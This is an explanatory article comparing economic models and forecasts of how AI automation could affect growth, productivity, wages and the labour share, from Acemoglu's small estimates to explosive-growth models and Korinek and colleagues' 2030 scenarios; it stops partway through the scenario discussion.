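# Forecasting the economic effects of AI from the automation of physical work to superintelligence

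## What a long-run AI growth forecast has to predict

Long-run forecasts of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how output, wages and the rate of economic growth will change as machines take over more of the work that people do now. Universities, central banks, investment banks and AI companies all publish them. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) traces economists' interest in the subject back to at least 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that AI would soon replace all human labour. Simon was wrong about the date, and Trammell and Korinek take his mistake as a warning against being certain of any particular timeline.

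A forecaster has to predict which work machines will be able to do and when, how quickly firms will adopt them, how much more the economy will then produce, and who will receive the income. Little can be concluded from capability alone, because amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, as Korinek, who leads research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

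### Output, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, a little over $30 trillion in the United States. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per person, the usual measure of average income. Only forecasts of total GDP include population growth, so the two kinds of forecast can differ by half a percentage point a year or more even when they agree about AI. GDP also leaves out much that people care about. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, suggests that better health could matter more than any effect AI has on growth, and extra years of healthy life hardly register in GDP.

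Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that in the US private business sector in 2025, output rose by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%, giving a TFP gain of 0.8% after rounding. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, usually grows faster than TFP because it also rises when each worker has more equipment. The difference matters when comparing forecasts. In 2024 the OECD, a grouping of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the same estimate as 0.4 to 0.9 points in terms of labour productivity.

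The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive; the rest goes to the owners of capital. The official US series divides labour compensation by current-dollar output, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service. It stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. But Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) start their model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* from 60%. Because starting points depend on the measure, it is safer to compare the changes that two forecasts project than their final levels.

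Pay does not have to fall when labour's share of output falls. If the share drops from 60% to 45% while output grows by a third, workers as a group earn the same as before. If output doubles instead, they earn 50% more.

Long-run forecasts also depend on the distinction between level effects and growth effects. A level effect is a one-off rise in output, after which the economy grows at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Machines of Mind* (2023), which Cunningham summarises, includes both. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, the level effect is 18%, which arrives over ten years. A further projection adds one percentage point to annual growth indefinitely, on the reasoning that more productive researchers also innovate faster. With baseline productivity growth of 1.5%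 a year, output after 20 years is about a third higher than at the start without AI, nearly 60% higher with the level effect alone, and over 90% higher with both. The growth effect adds less than the level effect at first, but overtakes it after about 17 years and the gap keeps widening, so a forecast for 2050 depends much more on growth effects than a forecast for 2030 does.

### Production as a bundle of tasks

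Most of the models connect what AI can do to what an economy produces by treating production as a bundle of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse, who draws blood, sorts incoming patients by urgency, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI might take over the charting and the ordering, and it can help draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. It may also create a new task, such as checking how well an AI system sorts the patients.

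How much total output rises when one task improves depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers increase the quantity they use of it, relative to the other, by σ%. Trammell and Korinek illustrate σ = 0 with left and right shoes, since nobody buys more left shoes than right ones, however cheap the left ones become. When σ is very high, buyers take whichever task is cheaper.

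Take a hospital with two tasks, paperwork and bedside care, that each account for half its costs. Let paperwork rise to *a* times its starting quantity and bedside care to *b* times. The hospital's output, relative to where it began, is then

Y = [½ a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues assume, the formula reduces to Y = 2/(1/a + 1/b). At σ = 1, it becomes the square root of a × b. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies the amount of paperwork done and bedside care stays the same.

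| σ | Output when paperwork rises 10-fold | Output when paperwork rises 100-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When σ is below 1, every task is essential and output has a ceiling, however much paperwork AI does. At σ = 0.5, that ceiling is only double the hospital's starting output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links, because the scarcest of them limits total output. The table slightly understates the gain, since a real hospital would move some of its clerks to the wards. If clerks can move freely and are as good at the new job, the tenfold improvement at σ = 0.5 multiplies output by 2.3 instead of 1.8, and the ceiling rises from two to four times the starting output.

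The same parameter, σ, also affects who gets the income. When σ is below 1, whatever becomes plentiful takes a smaller share of total spending. Food is the standard example, since people spent more of their income on it when it was scarce. A task that AI makes almost free can therefore shrink to a very small share of the economy, while spending shifts towards the tasks that remain expensive.

### The stages a forecast may span

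Machines have long done single physical tasks. A combine harvester replaces dozens of farm workers, and robots weld and spray-paint cars. AI now does some cognitive work too, including much of the coding. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. AGI could design a house but couldn't lay the bricks without robots, so automating all work would require what Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls "AI plus advanced robots for physical tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive work.

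The order of these stages is an assumption, and so are their dates. Superintelligent software might arrive years before a robot that can mend a boiler, or robots good enough for most manual jobs might spread while some cognitive work still needs people. Economic models mostly take the order and dates as given. Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, in Cunningham's summary, produces growth of about 18% a year when machines can do all tasks within 20 years, and has a faster variant in which they need only five. Both timelines are assumptions made to see what would follow, and the model contains no evidence for either. A separate model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out rapid advances in robotics and stops at 2030 largely for that reason. Someone who expects capable robots by 2029 would have to change that model before using its results.

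### From levels to growth rates

Some forecasts give the future size of an economy and others its growth rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, average annual growth is M^(1/T) − 1. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time averages 16.6%. Goldman Sachs's 2023 projection that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, which Cunningham also lists, comes to only about 0.7% of extra growth a year.

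The differences become very large over 25 years. The last column applies each rate to a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States economy, at constant prices.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 25 years (start = 1) | From $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 | $49 trillion |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 | $102 trillion |
| 15% | 5 | 33 | $990 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 | $21,000 trillion |

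A country growing at 5% a year becomes as much richer in 25 years as it would in about 60 years at 2%. Growth of 30% a year is too far outside ordinary experience for such a comparison to help, and it makes more sense to ask whether anything could sustain that pace for 25 years.

A single year's growth rate is a poor guide to how much AI has raised GDP in total. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, yet GDP in that year is only 32% higher than it would be without AI, because nearly all the acceleration comes after 2027.

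### The spread, and what kind of claim each figure is

Cunningham's table lists fourteen estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They run from 0.07 percentage points (the economist Daron Acemoglu) to 30 (GATE, a simulation from the research institute Epoch AI). Twelve are below 3 points. The other two, 18 and 30, come from models in which machines eventually do most or all work. The gap between these two and the rest fits the view in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) that the range is more than a forecasting disagreement, since the models make different assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation.

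The fourteen are also not all the same kind of claim. A forecast in the strict sense is what its author expects to happen, ideally with probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey from March 2026, the median respondent in each of five groups expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Respondents also gave a conditional forecast, which assumes that a stated scenario comes true. The experts' forecast rose to around 4% in the scenario of rapid AI progress. Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one requires a probability for the scenario. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 4% growth with it and 2% without it, expects 2.4% growth on average.

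Over long periods, the mean of a growth forecast can be far higher than the median. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the economy grows 30% a year for 25 years, and otherwise expects 2% a year. The median outcome is an economy 1.6 times its present size, while the mean is 72 times, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Both numbers summarise the same beliefs, so a long-run forecast is of little use unless it specifies whether it is a mean or a median.

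A scenario works out the consequences of a set of assumptions and leaves open how likely those assumptions are. Korinek and colleagues write that their three scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed their draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

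A possibility result is more abstract still. It is a mathematical demonstration that growth accelerates if machines can replace labour closely enough and certain other conditions hold. Trammell and Korinek's survey collects such results and offers no probabilities. The possible effects range from a fall in the growth rate, through a permanent rise, to a path on which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek say that physics rules out this last case, a mathematical singularity, but they include it because an economy might follow such a path for a while, until land or energy ran short. A possibility result is consistent with present growth of 2% and is not evidence that growth will reach 30%. It is useful for identifying which conditions to check.

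Press reports often blur all this. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* was headlined "Anthropic sees US GDP soar 32% by 2030", although the article explains that the scenarios are not forecasts. The headline also gets the growth figure wrong. In that scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and over 40% higher than today. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes 30% annual growth as one of the "breathless predictions" that dominate public debate. GATE produces that figure under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that it is not a personal prediction for the United States over the next ten years, citing longer timelines for such growth and doubts about the model.

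## Choosing a baseline from historical growth

Forecasters need a baseline, the growth they would expect without AI, to estimate how much AI will add. Most people take the baseline from history, and the result depends largely on the period they choose. US income per person has grown about 2% a year since the nineteenth century, which suggests that it will keep growing at that rate. Estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years show growth speeding up, and a simple curve fitted to them reaches infinity before 2050.

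### The case for about 2% a year

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimates that US GDP per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only real departure. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) starts in 1820 and gets 1.7%. Over 75 years, income would grow 3.5-fold at 1.7% a year and 4.4-fold at 2%.

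Over this time Americans adopted electricity, cars, computers and the internet, and growth stayed close to its trend. That is the main reason to doubt that AI will change growth much. It also complicates the choice of baseline, because the 2% already includes whatever those inventions contributed, and growth might have slowed without a new one every few decades. If AI is the next in the series, the 2% baseline already includes its contribution, and a forecaster who adds half a point for AI is counting it twice. Adding the half point makes sense only if other inventions would have kept growth at 2% without AI.

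The trend also describes only one rich country. Davidson finds it less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by adopting existing technology, so a baseline for the world has to add catch-up growth and population growth to growth at the frontier. Roodman gives 2.5% a year or less as the natural expectation for growth in total world output this century. Catch-up growth eventually runs out, and even in the UN's high projection, population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100.

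Official forecasters expect growth below the historical average. In its long-term budget outlook of March 2025, the US Congressional Budget Office projected that real GDP would grow by about 1.6% a year over the following 30 years, largely because it expects the labour force to grow slowly. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1% a year in November 2025.

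Economists have no settled explanation of why US growth has been so steady. Most of the papers Davidson looked at that project world output to 2100 simply assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate. In the models that do explain steady growth, a growing number of researchers makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If population growth slows, the number of researchers grows more slowly too, and so does income. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible. Roodman is less sure that population explains the steadiness, since US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while economic growth per person hardly changed.

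### The case for accelerating growth

In Roodman's series, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% in about 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took over 6,000 years and the second took 500. Extending the pattern suggests growth of 30% a year within decades.

The simplest equation with this behaviour makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

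g = s × Y^B

Here g is the growth rate, Y is output, and s and B are constants. Growth is steady if B is zero, while a larger economy grows faster if B is above zero. The usual justification for a B above zero is that a larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at the same time.

Any B above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date. Take B = 0.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6, and the whole endless series of doublings adds up to just 63 years. In general, the equation implies that Y^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. Output becomes infinite when that quantity hits zero, which happens after

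1 / (B × g) years,

where g is the growth rate today.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a war in one century affects the size of the economy in the next. He then fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The fitted value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. The model's probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

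Under the formula above, with B at 0.55, output would become infinite 28 years after 2019 only if the world economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. Starting from 3.7%, the same formula gives 49 years, or a date of about 2068. Roodman's earlier date therefore assumes that growth will soon jump to the rate that past experience implies for an economy of this size.

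Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves something out. In one simulation where production uses up natural resources, output begins to explode and then collapses to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a great increase in output.

The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into growth modes, periods that each have their own steady growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three modes to world output since two million BCE. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years under industry once the change from farming is complete. Each new mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before it. If the next mode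 brings a similar speedup, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's method is much less informative about when this would happen. If the industrial mode ends after as much growth as the hunting or farming mode did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of measuring the growth in each mode gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson tried the model on data up to 1900, it predicted a 22-fold increase in world output by 2000. The actual increase was 37-fold.

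A more basic problem is that the whole pattern rests on two or three transitions. Growth since Hanson wrote has also been slower than the model implies. In the model, the world economy's doubling time falls gradually from about 15 years in 2000 towards 6.3 years, which means growth of almost 12% a year. The doubling that began in 2000 took 19 years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

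### How well the acceleration argument holds up

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population and income per person, starting from a subsistence income of $400 a year. Before 1500, most of the income figures are interpolations that rise and fall with population. The series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures Roodman uses, acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

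Roodman refitted the model to several versions of the data:

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Oldest figures cut by 63%, later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Oldest figures raised 2.7-fold, later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Series from 1 million BCE, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Series from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
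| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World population instead of output | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures barely change the projected date, as long as they all go in the same direction. The modern figures matter more. Data up to 2000 give a date of 2031, and adding data through 2019 moves it to 2047. If growth continues at its recent pace, the date will keep moving later.

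We can't tell from the table whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps, because the shape of the curve stays much the same if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. Ben Garfinkel's post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* takes up this dispute. It rejects the version of the equation in which growth is proportional to output (B = 1), and cites radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Roodman replies in the comments that any B above zero still leads to infinity, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't settle the matter. But Roodman also accepts that growth may have come in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that this would weaken the case for another acceleration without removing it, since an economy that has accelerated before could do so again.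 That seems right, but a handful of jumps gives very little basis for predicting when the next would come.

The slowdown since about 1960 is harder to explain away. Roodman tests the model by fitting it only to data before each date and then predicting the next figure. Actual world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates the steadier growth of recent decades. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular essay about the same pattern, is named after the year the acceleration stopped.

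Trammell and Korinek point out that world growth rose as one country after another industrialised, which may also explain part of the earlier acceleration. This could have happened even if growth in the leading countries did not speed up, and this source of acceleration ends once every country has industrialised.

The slowdown in population growth best explains the break. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

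According to Davidson, growth for most of history came from a feedback loop: more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as they became better off. Growth per person at the frontier then stayed roughly constant, as models of this loop predict. The break appears later in world data because population growth elsewhere kept speeding up until the 1960s.

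Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do the work of people, including research, more output can fund more AI systems, which can produce more ideas. This would not require a rise in the birth rate. Many ordinary growth models also predict growth above 30% a year once machines can replace workers closely enough. Davidson also argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another large rise, since growth has risen greatly before and nobody fully understands why.

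Davidson considers several objections to this. Growth of 30% is far outside anything on record, no part of the economy shows signs of it, and a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back everything else. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Based on the historical data alone, he would rely more on the 2% trend for the near future and give the accelerating trend more weight at longer horizons.

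If the population explanation is correct, the accelerating curve is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of AI. The curve would apply again only if AI or something like it repaired the broken loop, so it already includes the effect that the forecaster is trying to estimate. The 2% trend, or something lower, is a better baseline, and forecasters can then treat renewed acceleration as one possible effect of AI.

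### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A forecaster can also look for signs that an acceleration has begun, rather than extending a curve. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, a lower threshold than infinite output. In his model, cheap computing produces such growth only if the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs or goods is above 1, so that spending shifts towards the part of the economy that improves fastest.

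Nordhaus turned this into seven tests on US data, most of them running from 1960 to 2012 or 2013:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on products whose productivity rises fastest | No such shift | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No acceleration | No |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Share rising slowly | Yes |
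| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | Ratio fell in all three periods | No |
| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Business pay per hour rose 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 2.6% in 1990–2000 and 1.5% in 2000–2013 | No |

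Two of the seven passed, but their trends were so slow that extending them put the singularity at least a century away. Even the result for information capital was mixed, because computers and other information-processing equipment made up a smaller share of capital in 2012 than in 1990.

These results are evidence against a singularity already under way in 2013. They are much weaker evidence against one that begins suddenly, because extending a slow trend by a century assumes that nothing interrupts it. The data also end about a decade before businesses began using large language models.

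Nordhaus (2021) revised the list, replacing the tests of capital goods prices and wages with tests of how easily capital can replace labour and whether official statistics miss productivity growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now uses the revised list, following a collection of indicators and applying fixed rules to judge how strongly each one points to a takeoff. The lab warns that its indicators are consistent with a takeoff but don't prove that one is coming.

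Recent US figures look much like Nordhaus's results. Capital's share of income is still rising, but TFP growth in 2025 was too slow to suggest an acceleration.

### How uncertain growth was before AI entered

Even without AI, nobody could forecast a century of growth with much precision. In a survey by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), experts' mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Davidson notes that a normal distribution fits the answers well, which implies a 90% interval of about 0.3% to 3.9% a year. Over 90 years, growth at the low end would raise average income by about 30%, while growth at the high end would multiply it by about 31.

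Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model of GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Their forecasts for the next hundred years were very uncertain, even after taking into account what the countries have in common.

Many estimates of AI's effect are small by comparison. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year is about a sixteenth of a standard deviation in the expert survey. Such an estimate can still be correct as the difference between growth with AI and growth without it. But it hardly changes the range of growth rates a forecaster should expect, and no one could confirm it by looking at total growth.

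The survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth. Every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5% a year. But the organisers showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They might have given wider intervals if they had seen data from a longer period and been asked about AI.

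If a forecaster accepts the survey's distribution but gives a 10% chance to an acceleration like Roodman's, the median growth forecast rises only from 2.1% to about 2.25% a year. But the mean forecast of output becomes infinite, as it would even with a 0.1% chance. Roodman points out this property in the comments on Garfinkel's post. The mean is therefore useless for combining the two histories. A forecaster who takes both seriously should state the probability of an acceleration separately and give a median and an interval for the case without one.

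## Estimating the gain from partial automation of cognitive work

Several of the lowest forecasts in Cunningham's table come from one short formula, which Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied to the United States:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms can profitably automate × cost saving × labour share

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with tasks worth 20% of the economy. He assumes that over ten years firms find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these, or 4.6% of the economy, and that AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the total falls by about 14%. A 14% saving on 4.6% of the economy is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

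Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much. Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model, but its TFP result is close to a product of the same kind. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
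|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share profitably automated | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.80 (in logarithms) |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 14.4% over six years |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 2.25 |

The choice of exposure figure affects the estimate most. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's 60% for exposure and changed nothing else, the gain would have been 2.0%. Changing only the profitable automation figure to theirs gives 1.4%, and changing only the cost saving gives 1.0%. The choice of labour share makes little difference. An early draft of Acemoglu's paper put the gain at 0.71%, which is what the formula gives with a labour share of 57%.

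### Why small savings add up, and when they don't

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem (1978). In an efficient economy, a small fall in the cost of one task raises TFP by the size of the fall times the task's share of total spending. Suppose firms spend 1% of GDP on checking contracts and AI makes the checking 10% cheaper. They can check as many contracts as before and have 0.1% of GDP left for other things. Rearranging their work around the cheaper task would gain them only a little more, since they had already chosen the cheapest mix at the old prices. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know σ. Whether AI replaces the person checking the contract or helps them work faster doesn't matter for TFP either, but it greatly affects who receives the income.

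The approximation is less accurate for large savings. In the hospital described earlier, paperwork is half of all costs and σ is 0.5. If AI makes paperwork 10% cheaper, the formula gives a 5% saving in total costs, and the exact answer is 5.1%. If AI makes it 90% cheaper, the formula gives 45%, but the exact answer is 57%, because the hospital can save a lot by using more paperwork and less of everything else.

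Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so a 55% cut in cost counts as 0.80. The formula then overstates the gain because it doesn't account for tasks shrinking as a share of spending when they get cheaper. It gives 14.4% for their extreme scenario, while their full model gives 13.4%, including a few tenths of a point from faster research. Using 0.55 instead of 0.80 would understate the gain, at 9.9%. For a scenario this large, a forecaster should solve the full model.

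Even an exact calculation would cover only the gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be too low because it leaves out the automation of research. They also warn that it could be too high if the few large firms that dominate the supply of data and computing power keep out innovative rivals.

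An estimate based on a one-off cost saving also leaves out the gains that come after a machine takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm with steadily improving machines switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines keep improving faster than people, historically by at least 3 percentage points a year. At that rate, a task that costs the same either way today is 26% cheaper by machine than by worker after ten years, and 46% cheaper after twenty.

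### The evidence behind each input

Acemoglu's 20% exposure estimate comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who rated whether language models could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that work requires rather than tasks. That 60% is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. Much of the tenfold gap between the forecasts therefore comes from different definitions of exposure, and only partly from disagreement about what AI can do.

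The 23% figure for profitable automation has the weakest connection to today's AI. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, because good cost data existed for it. They found that at current costs US firms would profit from automating 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu applies this figure to AI in general and holds it fixed for a decade. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share of vision tasks to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

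The estimates of cost savings come from experiments with particular groups of workers. AI produced gains of about 56% for programmers and 40% for analysts. For customer service staff, the gain was about 14% in their first month with the tool and 25% or more later. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because he considers their test task too narrow, and averages 40% and 14% to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel include them, use the later figure for customer service, and get an average of 40%. Both choices are defensible, but three experiments are weak evidence for the saving across the whole economy.

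Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by setting every input to the lowest and then the highest value they consider plausible. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of this range. He also argues that the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that allowing for harder tasks would reduce the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

### Other estimates from the same framework

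Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Cunningham's summary, 42% of jobs meet this test, firms eventually automate 23% of the exposed work, and labour savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. On these assumptions, AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Its contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and fades as adoption slows, so AI raises the level of GDP rather than its long-run growth rate.

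The International Monetary Fund's 2025 study of Europe also starts from Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and cost savings, and projects a gain of about 1% over five years. All three estimates use the same 23% adoption figure from computer vision, so their similar results are much weaker evidence than similar results from three independent studies would be.

The OECD's 2024 estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year assumes cost savings of 30% and accounts for links between industries. Cheaper legal work, for example, lowers costs for the builders who buy it. But industries where AI helps little tend to become a larger part of the economy, which slows average growth. A 2025 follow-up put the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50% lower in several other large economies.

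According to Charter97's *ИИ может удвоить рост производительности труда* (2025), a Russian translation of a TIME article, Anthropic researchers took 100,000 work conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Extrapolated to the whole economy, the time savings would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, or 1.1 points to TFP growth. But the calculation leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's answers and assumes they use all the time they save productively. It also assumes AI stays at its 2025 abilities, which lowers the estimate. *AI Economics* (2026) gives a range of 0.7 to 1.8 points for Anthropic's usage-based estimates.

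### Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI directly affects only the tasks done in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of US workers. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so AI affects all other workers, such as electricians and care workers, only indirectly.

Each scenario specifies how much work AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks it creates for people. The results are for the start of 2030.

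| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, as a share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where firms use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
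| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI affects 14% of tasks, based on how people use Claude at work, and does 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Reaching 30% by the start of 2030, as in the extreme scenario, would require a 21-fold increase in three and a half years, while the modest scenario requires a threefold increase. More of the increase in the extreme scenario comes from adoption, which rises sixfold, than from the range of tasks AI affects, which rises less than fourfold.

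The savings per task start at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, based on field trials and leading firms, which is about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude. The 2030 values are assumptions. The assumed share of tasks affected ranges from the low end to near the high end of what Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible.

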